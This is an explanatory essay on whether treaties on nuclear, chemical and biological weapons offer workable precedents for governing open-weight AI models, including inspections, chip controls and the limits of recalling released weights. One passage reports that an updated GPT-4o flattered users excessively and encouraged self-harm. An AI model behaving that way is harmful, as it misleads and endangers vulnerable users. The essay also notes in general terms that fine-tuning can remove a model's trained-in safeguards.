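# Open-weight AI models and the nuclear, chemical and ozone treaty precedents

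## The argument that open weights make AI different

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and change it. Researchers and officials have proposed international agreements to limit the dangers of AI. Supporters cite as precedents the treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the gases that destroy the ozone layer, which limited things that had already spread. Critics of the comparison answer that nobody could ever copy a warhead the way people copy files. How much that difference matters depends on what a treaty would control and what open weights let people do.

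### What weights are, and what their holder can do

A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers called weights, and predicts the text that should come next. The developer sets the weights through training. The model predicts a passage, and software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. For the strongest models, this process is repeated over trillions of words on large clusters of specialised chips. The finished weights are stored as a set of files.

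Running the trained model to get answers is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning briefly resumes training on a small body of text chosen to change the model's behaviour, for example to improve its Swahili or stop it refusing requests. Release is the simplest step, because the developer only has to put the files on a public website.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send requests to a service. Some arrangements fall between closed and open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI's customers can fine-tune through the company's service without holding the weights, whereas anyone can download Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The report uses "open-weight" rather than the more common "open source" because most developers who publish weights do not release the training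 code and data. Someone who downloads such a model can run and alter it, but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

Someone who holds a model's files can still do much that a customer of a closed service cannot. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) starts with safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards are filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs, and the holder can leave these off. Others are trained into the model, and the holder can remove these by fine-tuning. Nobody monitors the holder in either case.

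The developer also cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI removed the faulty version from its service and restored an earlier one. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has over three million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it but could have done nothing about the copies already downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists more of what a developer gives up with each download: monitoring, limits on how fast anyone can use the model, the power to cut off an abuser, safety updates, and the option of shutting the model down.

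### The argument in steps

From these facts critics build a case against any AI treaty. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. Past treaties on dangerous technologies worked because the thing they controlled was physical, costly to make, made by few and traceable.
2. The weights of a released model are none of these.
3. A treaty cannot work on a thing that is none of these.
4. So a treaty on AI cannot work.

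The third step, which critics usually leave unstated, is that the treaties could not have succeeded without scarce materials. The conclusion depends on this step, because scarcity could have helped a treaty succeed without being necessary.

There is some evidence that weapons can be restrained even when they are easy to obtain. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews many historical attempts to restrain weapons and explains success mainly by a weapon's military value, how horrible people find it, how clear the rule is, whether states can check on one another, and how many of them have to agree. Expanding bullets are cheap and common, and police forces use them, yet many states renounce their use in war. This helps supporters of a treaty less than it may seem to, because on Scharre and Lamberth's account armies keep to such rules largely for fear that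 the enemy will respond in kind, and a lone person with a downloaded model has no enemy army to fear. Scharre and Lamberth also grant that the more widely a weapon has spread, the harder it is to control.

The second premise is true of copies of a model's weights and only partly true of the originals. A released file is not physical in any useful sense, and it cannot be traced. But the first set of weights for a leading model is very expensive to make, and few organisations can make one. Once those weights exist, copying them takes only some disk space, whereas every additional bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium.

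The argument's last line also jumps from "released weights" to "AI". A treaty could regulate models that have not yet been released, or the data centres that train them, and the argument so far covers neither.

### Four acts a treaty might control

Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control agreements by the stage at which they apply: some keep states from acquiring the underlying technology, some ban making or stockpiling a weapon, some limit the number of weapons, and some restrict only their use in war. An AI treaty could similarly apply to any of four acts: making a model, releasing it, copying or modifying it, or running it at scale.

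The argument is strongest for copying and modifying. Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies, and they hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A treaty that required recalling a released model, or keeping its safeguards in place on every laptop, would require something no one knows how to do.

The argument extends to the making of models only if training a dangerous model is, or soon will be, so cheap or so easy to hide that those enforcing a treaty could not find the people doing it. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) contrasts two pictures of AI development. In the usual one, "Big Compute", a few companies train powerful models in huge data centres that are hard to conceal. In the other, "Proliferation", small models have dangerous abilities, some training goes on without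 regulators' knowledge, and training can be spread over many scattered machines. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. If that holds, a treaty on training could delay small groups from gaining a given ability but could not prevent it permanently. The strongest models of the day may still be expensive, since the leading companies can spend the savings on training more capable ones. Kembery also warns that the shrinking of models may reach limits that nobody can yet foresee.

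It is odd to call release uncontrollable, because a known organisation does it in public, on a date it chooses. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Critics take this as a reason to despair of control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that what anyone does before release matters all the more. For their argument to cover release, critics would have to add that some capable developer will always stay outside the treaty or defy it, or that thieves will steal and publish what developers hold back. Either may be true, but these are claims about politics and security, and the ease of copying files does not settle them. Limiting release would also have drawbacks, because Tse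 and colleagues count independent safety research, local control of data and competition among the things that open weights make possible.

Running a model at scale, whether to serve many users or to keep thousands of copies working at once, takes chips and electricity even when the weights are freely available. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-model developer Z.AI, judge that even serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They therefore expect misuse of those models to come mostly from well-resourced actors. Critics have to assume that the harm in question requires little computing. That is plausible for some harms, since a person who wants advice on growing a pathogen needs only one copy of a model, but much less plausible for an operation that depends on thousands of copies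 working around the clock.

### What it would mean for the argument to win

People who say that open weights "defeat" the case for a treaty can mean three things. The strongest claim is that no treaty on AI is possible, which is the conclusion of the numbered argument. A weaker claim is that a treaty would fail to stop some misuse. The third is that a treaty could work but would need a different design from the treaties that supporters usually cite.

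The weaker claim is almost certainly true, but it proves little by itself. Scharre and Lamberth write that few arms control agreements have had no violations and that even the most successful have had exceptions, but they still consider partial success valuable where it reduces harm. A critic can answer that leaks matter more for AI, because people can make as many copies as they like of one escaped set of weights, while an escaped warhead remains a single warhead. Tse and colleagues make the same point about a model stripped of its safeguards, since a single modification can serve many users. So a treaty that stops nine releases in ten may prevent far less than nine tenths of the harm, at least if the tenth model is as capable as the rest.

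### Who makes the argument, and how far they take it

Critics rarely go as far in print as the numbered version of the argument, but the objection itself is common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found doubts in several of them about whether an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could monitor something as diffuse and fast-changing as software. According to Hatz, even Sastry and colleagues, who make the best-known case for governing AI through its chips, concede that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

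Pan and Cheng (2025) make the argument most sharply in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, in the April 2025 issue of *Arms Control Today*. They wrote it soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with a strong open model. They argue that such a model is cheap to train, runs on local hardware and can be fine-tuned by anyone, so the hope of detecting its misuse for weapons of mass destruction "has gone out the window". They explicitly state the argument's extra premises, that it no longer takes a billion-dollar company to make a frontier model or to run one. Tse and colleagues, writing a year and a half later, disagree about running one, at least for the largest models.

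Pan and Cheng conclude that governance modelled on nuclear verification is "no longer sufficient". They propose an international treaty of a different design, borrowed from climate policy. Developers and consumers of AI would pay a global tax, set for each product by how much it could contribute to such weapons. Developers could offset their costs by helping to counter proliferation. A club of responsible firms would get tax credits and freer trade in chips, while countries that failed in their duties would face tariffs. The proposal is a little hard to reconcile with their opening, because a tax on developers works only if there are few enough of them to find.

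In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) base their argument on the fact that models are digital. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, but once a developer has released a model openly, they write, "very little can be done to prevent its widespread use and proliferation". They are more hopeful about controlling development, because only a few countries produce chips powerful enough to train advanced models, and restrictions could limit who builds them. They would put most of the effort into rules of conduct, modeled on the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by cyberattack, or on the Outer Space Treaty, which holds states responsible for what their companies do. Because such rules bind governments, they leave open what to do about private individuals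 who download a model, although those individuals are the reason copying is alarming.

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* extends the argument furthest into how models are made. It treats the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them. On this view, AI has no such input, because smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, a few firms' current hold on chip-making will not last, and better algorithms can substitute for hardware. Even without smuggling, controlling the best models would miss most of the consequential uses if open models a step behind them are good enough for most business, criminal and military work. The commentary still ends by recommending international standards bodies and agreements such as the Law of the Sea convention.

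The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has been more cautious. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project to find out how well existing non-proliferation and arms control frameworks would cope with AI, with open-source language models as one of two case studies. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which UNIDIR published in November 2026, examines the growing risk that malicious non-state actors will obtain such models and why policy has yet to keep pace with innovation, a much milder position than saying that policy can never catch up.

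The bold version of the argument appears in the debate over national bans. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who holds that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans while bad actors abroad kept downloading. This objection has force against one country acting alone, but less against a treaty, which is meant to leave fewer places abroad where the rule does not apply.

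Opponents of this argument accept nearly all of its claims about copying but think a treaty should target other steps. They argue that training the strongest models, releasing them and running them at scale still depend on a small number of firms, states and chip makers, which an agreement could bind. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, but that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the steps that few actors can perform. MacCarthy would add the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that rent out computing power, and would seek cooperation with China on what American law can't reach. The case for such a treaty depends on these steps staying limited to a few actors for long enough to make an agreement worthwhile.

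## Nuclear weapons: the knowledge spread but the material stayed scarce

Hatz found that proposals for containing the gravest risks of AI borrow mostly from nuclear history. Few actors could make the explosive material for a nuclear weapon. A fission bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which is at least a fifth uranium-235, compared with under one per cent in natural uranium. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) calls getting this material the hardest step and describes designing and assembling the bomb as relatively simple, a difference that the main nuclear treaty relies on.

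### How the treaty and its inspections work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they may use nuclear energy peacefully, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

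The promise needs checks because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if their operators rearrange them. So the treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept "safeguards", which are inspections and other checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the IAEA (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025.

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A state first declares its nuclear facilities, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites, and reports their layout and the material they hold. Plant operators then keep accounts. At the end of each period they work out how much material ought to be there and compare it with what they can measure:

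unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In plants that handle powders and liquids, small measurement errors mean the gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely exactly zero. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is too big for error to explain.

Inspectors also check the accounts on site. Baker describes much of this work as simple, such as counting containers, tipping them to test their weight, holding up radiation detectors and sending samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched a store since the last visit. Inspectors measure many containers roughly to catch a state that empties a few, and measure a random sample precisely to catch one that takes a little from many. If a state takes 100 grams of plutonium from each of 80 cans in a store of 400, it gets 8 kilograms. An inspector who measures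 11 cans at random has a better than 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those 80. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the definition from the agency's glossary.

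The significant quantity is the size of loss that inspectors must detect. The deadline for detecting it depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested everything except the nuclear core. The deadline is one month for highly enriched uranium and three months or a year for less dangerous material. Baker reports that critics find both standards too lax. Some say that a bomb could require between an eighth and a half of the official amount, and that modern plants enrich uranium much faster than the IAEA assumed when setting the deadlines.

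If the accounts don't add up, the IAEA asks the state for an explanation and may recount the stock or request more access. If it can't verify compliance, it can report a serious case to the UN Security Council without proving that the state diverted anything. Governments then decide what to do, because the treaty sets no penalties. Verification is fairly cheap. It cost about $150 million in 2022, and in 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

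### The designs got out

None of this keeps anyone from learning how a bomb works. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, one of America's two nuclear weapon design laboratories, began testing how far outsiders could get without classified information. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb for an imaginary "Nth country" using only published literature. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified papers on the project, the physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' facial expressions wouldn't give anything away.

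The team chose a plutonium implosion bomb over the simpler uranium type dropped on Hiroshima, partly because it was a more interesting problem. After about three person-years, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in a lorry or a plane. A Livermore weapons designer later told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

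*Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) points out that the three physicists did not build anything. An appendix to the laboratory's report, written by C. R. Henry, describes what building would have required. To make 50 kilograms of plutonium, the imaginary country needed a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium. These would have cost about $60 million in 1960s money, then $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The design work also required capable physicists. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some of what a weapon maker has to understand, because much of the skill comes from practice.

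In 1979 the American government went to court to protect a more advanced secret, the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had worked it out from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article in November. The court's order against one publisher could not stop everyone else who had reached the same answer. But nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article, and anyone who tried would have needed a working fission bomb to set it off.

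Abdul Qadeer Khan did far more harm, because his information concerned the scarce step itself. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to the enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home. From the late 1980s his network of suppliers sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received drawings of a bomb. The trade became public after Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later. By then much of the network's information was in computer files, and no one could be sure they had found every copy.

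Libya bought a bomb design and thousands of centrifuge parts but never produced a useful amount of enriched uranium. Iran started from similar drawings and, with more engineers and about two decades of work, built enrichment plants that alarmed much of the world. So leaked information shortened the path to a bomb, especially when it explained how to make the material. But buyers still needed factories, specialised parts and years of practice, all of which other governments could notice.

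### Why the treaty held

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are now nine. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, attributes this partly to the verification system. According to Baker, no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the NPT, though seven have tried. North Korea, the closest to an exception, announced its withdrawal several years before it had a bomb. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the treaty's standard safeguards.

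Control of the material can't explain all of this. Many governments never wanted the bomb, or relied on a nuclear-armed ally. Scarce material gave inspectors something to check under the NPT, but the superpowers also had to want the treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, argue that it became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. In their view, it failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve America's lead.

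Inspectors also missed secret facilities that Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built. The original agreements covered only the facilities that states declared. Iraq hid part of its programme in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and came close to a bomb before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the work. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country that accepts it. Over half of the members without nuclear weapons have accepted it. Even with this access, Baker finds, inspectors learn where to look mainly from national intelligence agencies.

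Iran has since shown how quickly inspectors can lose track of material they once monitored. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) told Iran in July that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue. In November the IAEA's director general reported that inspectors had returned to most of the undamaged facilities, but Iran had still not accounted for the material at the damaged ones.

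### What a released model resembles

How much of this applies to AI depends on the analogy used. One option is to compare model weights to a bomb design and chips to plutonium. Weights and bomb designs are both information that can't be recalled once published, but neither does anything without hardware, and a treaty can control chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because computing power largely determines how capable a model is, much as the amount of fissile material influences the force of a bomb. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that large data centres, like nuclear plants, are easy to detect.

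Published weights are a lot like a weapon design for anyone who wants to train a new leading model or serve millions of users, because those tasks still require chips. The comparison is much weaker for someone who needs only one copy. The Livermore design was harmless until somebody built a reactor, whereas a released model already contains the result of its training compute and needs only a suitable computer and standard software to run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that public weights let a person with moderate expertise bypass the computing that training would have required.

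That supports comparing model weights to a finished weapon. But a warhead needs little besides a means of delivery, while a model's user may still need a laboratory to cause harm with its advice. Unlike a warhead, which has no innocent use, a model also has mostly innocent uses.

A third possibility is that the weights correspond to enriched uranium. Belfield and Sastry and colleagues, who advocate chip controls, both liken training a model to enriching uranium. On that comparison, the weights are the product of the expensive step, and the chips are the centrifuges. Sastry and colleagues admit that the comparison is inexact, since chips do the processing and are not the material being processed. This third version seems the most accurate, and it shows most clearly where nuclear history stops being a guide, because enriched uranium, unlike weights, can't be copied. An inspector who loses track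 of 25 kilograms of enriched uranium has lost roughly one bomb's worth, but no similar figure limits the damage from one leaked set of weights.

Chips are an imperfect parallel to uranium and plutonium even before a model is released, when controlling them has most to offer. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, which tells them a good deal about the state's purpose. Klyman and Piliero see no such line between peaceful and harmful uses of AI, where the system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Shavit notes that training for good and for criminal ends uses the same hardware and differs at most in code and data. Physics also fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, though experts dispute the figure, while the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. At the rate Kembery cites, a computing limit meant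 to stop anyone reaching today's level of ability would have to be a thousand times lower in five years.

Governments could also correct failures in the nuclear system in a way that they could not under a treaty on open weights. Iraq's secret programme led to stronger inspections, and inspectors could still find and dismantle what Iraq had built. After the release of a dangerous model's weights, better rules would apply only to later models. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls in place before such weights become widely available, and strong security around the weights that developers keep.

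### What researchers conclude about inspecting AI

Baker offers the most detailed comparison of nuclear verification with AI, and concludes with "qualified optimism". He considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips, with devices built into the chips to help show what they have been doing. Governments would object that inspectors might steal secrets, that checks cost too much and that nothing like this exists in law. Baker answers that they have overcome similar objections before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centres at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards, provided that ordinary consumer chips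 can't be used to get round the rules.

The optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, and on governments setting up a modest inspection system early and strengthening it later. Nuclear safeguards grew this way, starting with research reactors. The methods for checking chips were still far from ready in April 2026, when Ansari (2026) judged in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the devices a treaty would need most were also the least mature. Developing them and putting them into enough chips could take five and a half to eight years, about as long as chip-making may stay concentrated in a few hands. Baker examines only large-scale training, so the study offers no way to trace copies of a model already released.

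Nuclear safeguards rely mostly on accounts, seals and counting, which would work for chips too. This weakens the common objection that chips would be easier to smuggle. Sastry and colleagues expect chips to be harder to detect at ports and borders than nuclear material because chips aren't radioactive. But highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive, and a smuggler can shield it.

The lack of radiation matters more when searching for secret sites. Nuclear work scatters particles that can remain for years, and inspectors have found them in Iran by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker knows of no equivalent for AI. Electricity use reveals only the largest data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need only about 6 megawatts, which many existing data centres could supply. It therefore recommends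 tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. This is easier for advanced chips than for uranium because, as Baker notes, the chip supply chain is far more concentrated.

Hatz's review concludes that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails as a blueprint. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states and helps them avoid plans that have already gone wrong, such as freezing a single country's lead. Many of the works reviewed propose combining features of several institutions instead of copying the IAEA. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, compared compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and also expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid. The models it considers include the inspectorate in The Hague that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

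## Chemical and biological weapons: bans on things small groups can make

The record of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague, is a harder test of the critics' argument than nuclear inspection. The critics assume that a treaty can work only on something scarce. Bomb-grade uranium is scarce, but chlorine, which the German army released at Ypres in 1915, is so common that cities put it in drinking water. Governments agreed to ban chemical weapons anyway. They had already banned biological weapons, which are more like software because living things copy themselves.

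### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Its 193 members promise never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. Only four states have not joined: Israel, which signed but never ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan.

The negotiators defined a chemical weapon mainly by what its owner intends to do with it. Under this rule, the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or ingredient for making one counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a purpose the convention allows, such as industry, farming or medicine. The negotiators didn't rely on a list of forbidden substances because a list of everything poisonous would have shut down much of the chemical industry, while a short list would have missed any new ones that weapons laboratories invented. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*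 explains, the type and quantity must also suit the stated purpose. Inspectors can therefore check for signs of intent they can't observe directly, such as a laboratory holding a thousand times more of a chemical than its experiments need.

The rule proved useful in 2018, when attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that were on none of the convention's lists. The poison still counted as a chemical weapon because of its intended use. Members added the Novichoks to the lists the following year.

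Those lists, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW watches a chemical. Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry doesn't make them in large amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention. Chlorine isn't on any schedule, so only the general purpose criterion covers it.

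### Routine visits and the inspection nobody requests

Companies tell their governments which scheduled chemicals they handle above certain amounts, and the governments send these declarations to the OPCW in The Hague. Inspectors then visit some of the plants. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these visits as cooperative checks that a declaration is complete and accurate, not searches for crimes. By August 2025 inspectors had made 4,891 such visits in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference.

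The convention has a much stronger tool for secret sites. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, at very short notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection.

As of October 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors regularly rehearse for one, but the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists mundane obstacles they would face. For instance, 51 members had not said where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies it could use. Governments that wanted an investigation have instead asked for improvised missions, in places including Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain.

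Member states have had occasions to request a challenge inspection. In April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies bombed sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law article, argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. In September 2026, reports emerged that Sudan's army had built and used chlorine bombs. Former OPCW officials told The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) that the evidence looked like a chemical weapons programme, but the OPCW needed a mandate from its members. Several governments had formally asked Sudan for clarification, which is a milder step than requesting a challenge inspection.

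Governments have reasons not to demand a search. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of a site, and if the inspectors find nothing, the search helps to clear the accused. Governments would be reluctant for the same reasons under an AI treaty that let members demand a search of a suspicious data centre. The treaty's drafters might do better to make fairly intrusive visits routine, so that no government has to make an accusation to get one.

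### What the ban achieved against states

By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. They had also declared 97 factories for making such weapons, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI calls the convention one of the most successful disarmament treaties.

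The convention was only part of the reason countries destroyed their chemical weapons. Russia and the United States owned more than nine tenths of the declared tonnage, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American share in 1985, long before the convention existed. Both countries had nuclear weapons and modern air forces, so they could do without chemical weapons, which fits Scharre and Lamberth's emphasis on military value. Governments may value advanced AI far more. Still, the convention gave each country a way to confirm that the other was destroying its stock, and it extended the obligation to countries that had no plans to destroy theirs.

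Syria is the worst case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. An international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons, and the OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government cooperated with inspectors, who in August 2026 verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warns that the United States has since halted its funding for this kind of work.

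Many of the later Syrian attacks used chlorine, which is probably the best evidence in the chemical record for critics of an AI treaty. Inspectors could remove most of the government's sarin and close the factories, but they could not remove a chemical that waterworks need. Even so, Assad had lost most of a much deadlier arsenal. The convention also gave investigators a legal basis for naming the Syrian forces responsible, although that didn't stop the attacks.

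### Aum Shinrikyo

The convention's checks are much less suited to private groups. In June 1994 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against the group. Eight people died. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo underground, killing at least 13 people and sending more than 5,000 to hospital.

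Aum was small compared with a state, but it had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and several trained scientists. It had built a factory near Mount Fuji to make sarin by the tonne, but the factory never worked as planned. Members made the sarin used on the trains in a small, hurried batch after learning that the police were about to raid them.

The convention was not yet in force. Japan had signed it in 1993 but did not ratify it until six months after the Tokyo attack. Routine inspections probably would not have caught the sect anyway. Inspectors on routine visits see only declared plants, and Aum, which bought its supplies through front companies, was very unlikely to declare its factory to the government. A foreign government could in theory have demanded a challenge inspection if it had known where to look.

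The duty to pass national laws might have helped more. The convention requires each member to make it a crime for people and companies to do what it forbids states to do. In late 1994 Japanese investigators found traces of sarin by-products in soil near the sect's compound, but no Japanese law then specifically banned making the substance. Parliament passed one within weeks of the Tokyo attack. It is unclear whether an earlier law would have brought the police to the factory in time, but the evidence they held would at least have pointed to a crime.

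Aum's attack in Tokyo would count against the Chemical Weapons Convention if the treaty's main purpose were to stop terrorists, but its central aim was to end state arsenals and the industry that supplied them. The OPCW writes that the convention was "not designed specifically to deal with terrorism". The difference in scale between the Tokyo and Ghouta attacks, both of which used sarin, suggests why that aim was worth pursuing. Aum, with an impure batch and crude means of releasing it, killed at least 13 people in a crowded underground system. The attackers at Ghouta had military rockets, and the American government put the dead at more than 1,400. A treaty that removes the large stocks removes most of the killing power, even if it leaves small groups to the police.

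This defence works for chemicals because harming more people usually takes a good deal more of the substance, and large amounts require factories, deliveries and staff that somebody may notice. The number of people a biological weapon can harm doesn't depend on the amount produced in the same way.

### Organisms that copy themselves

A few bacteria can become a large stock, and a contagious disease keeps multiplying after its release. Of all the weapons that governments have tried to ban, biological weapons are the closest physical parallel to a file that anyone can copy. Nuclear inspectors can keep track of plutonium by accounting for its quantity, but this method fails for living organisms because a laboratory could account for every vial on Monday and have far more of the organism by Friday.

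Part of a biological weapon, the pathogen's genome sequence, can be shared as a file. Scientists publish the genomes of viruses and bacteria, including dangerous ones, because other researchers need them to develop tests and vaccines. In 2002 a team at Stony Brook University in New York announced that it had made infectious poliovirus using the published sequence and DNA ordered from a supplier. Nobody can recall published genomes, just as a developer can't recall released model weights.

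The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, also uses a general purpose criterion, under which members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the convention has no verification system. No agency inspects laboratories, and members have no binding duty to declare them. Members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on relevant research, but many don't file them, and no inspector checks those that are filed. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

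Diplomats spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. The argument had some basis, because the equipment for making vaccines differs little from the equipment for making weapons. AI developers raise a similar worry that inspectors might see their code.

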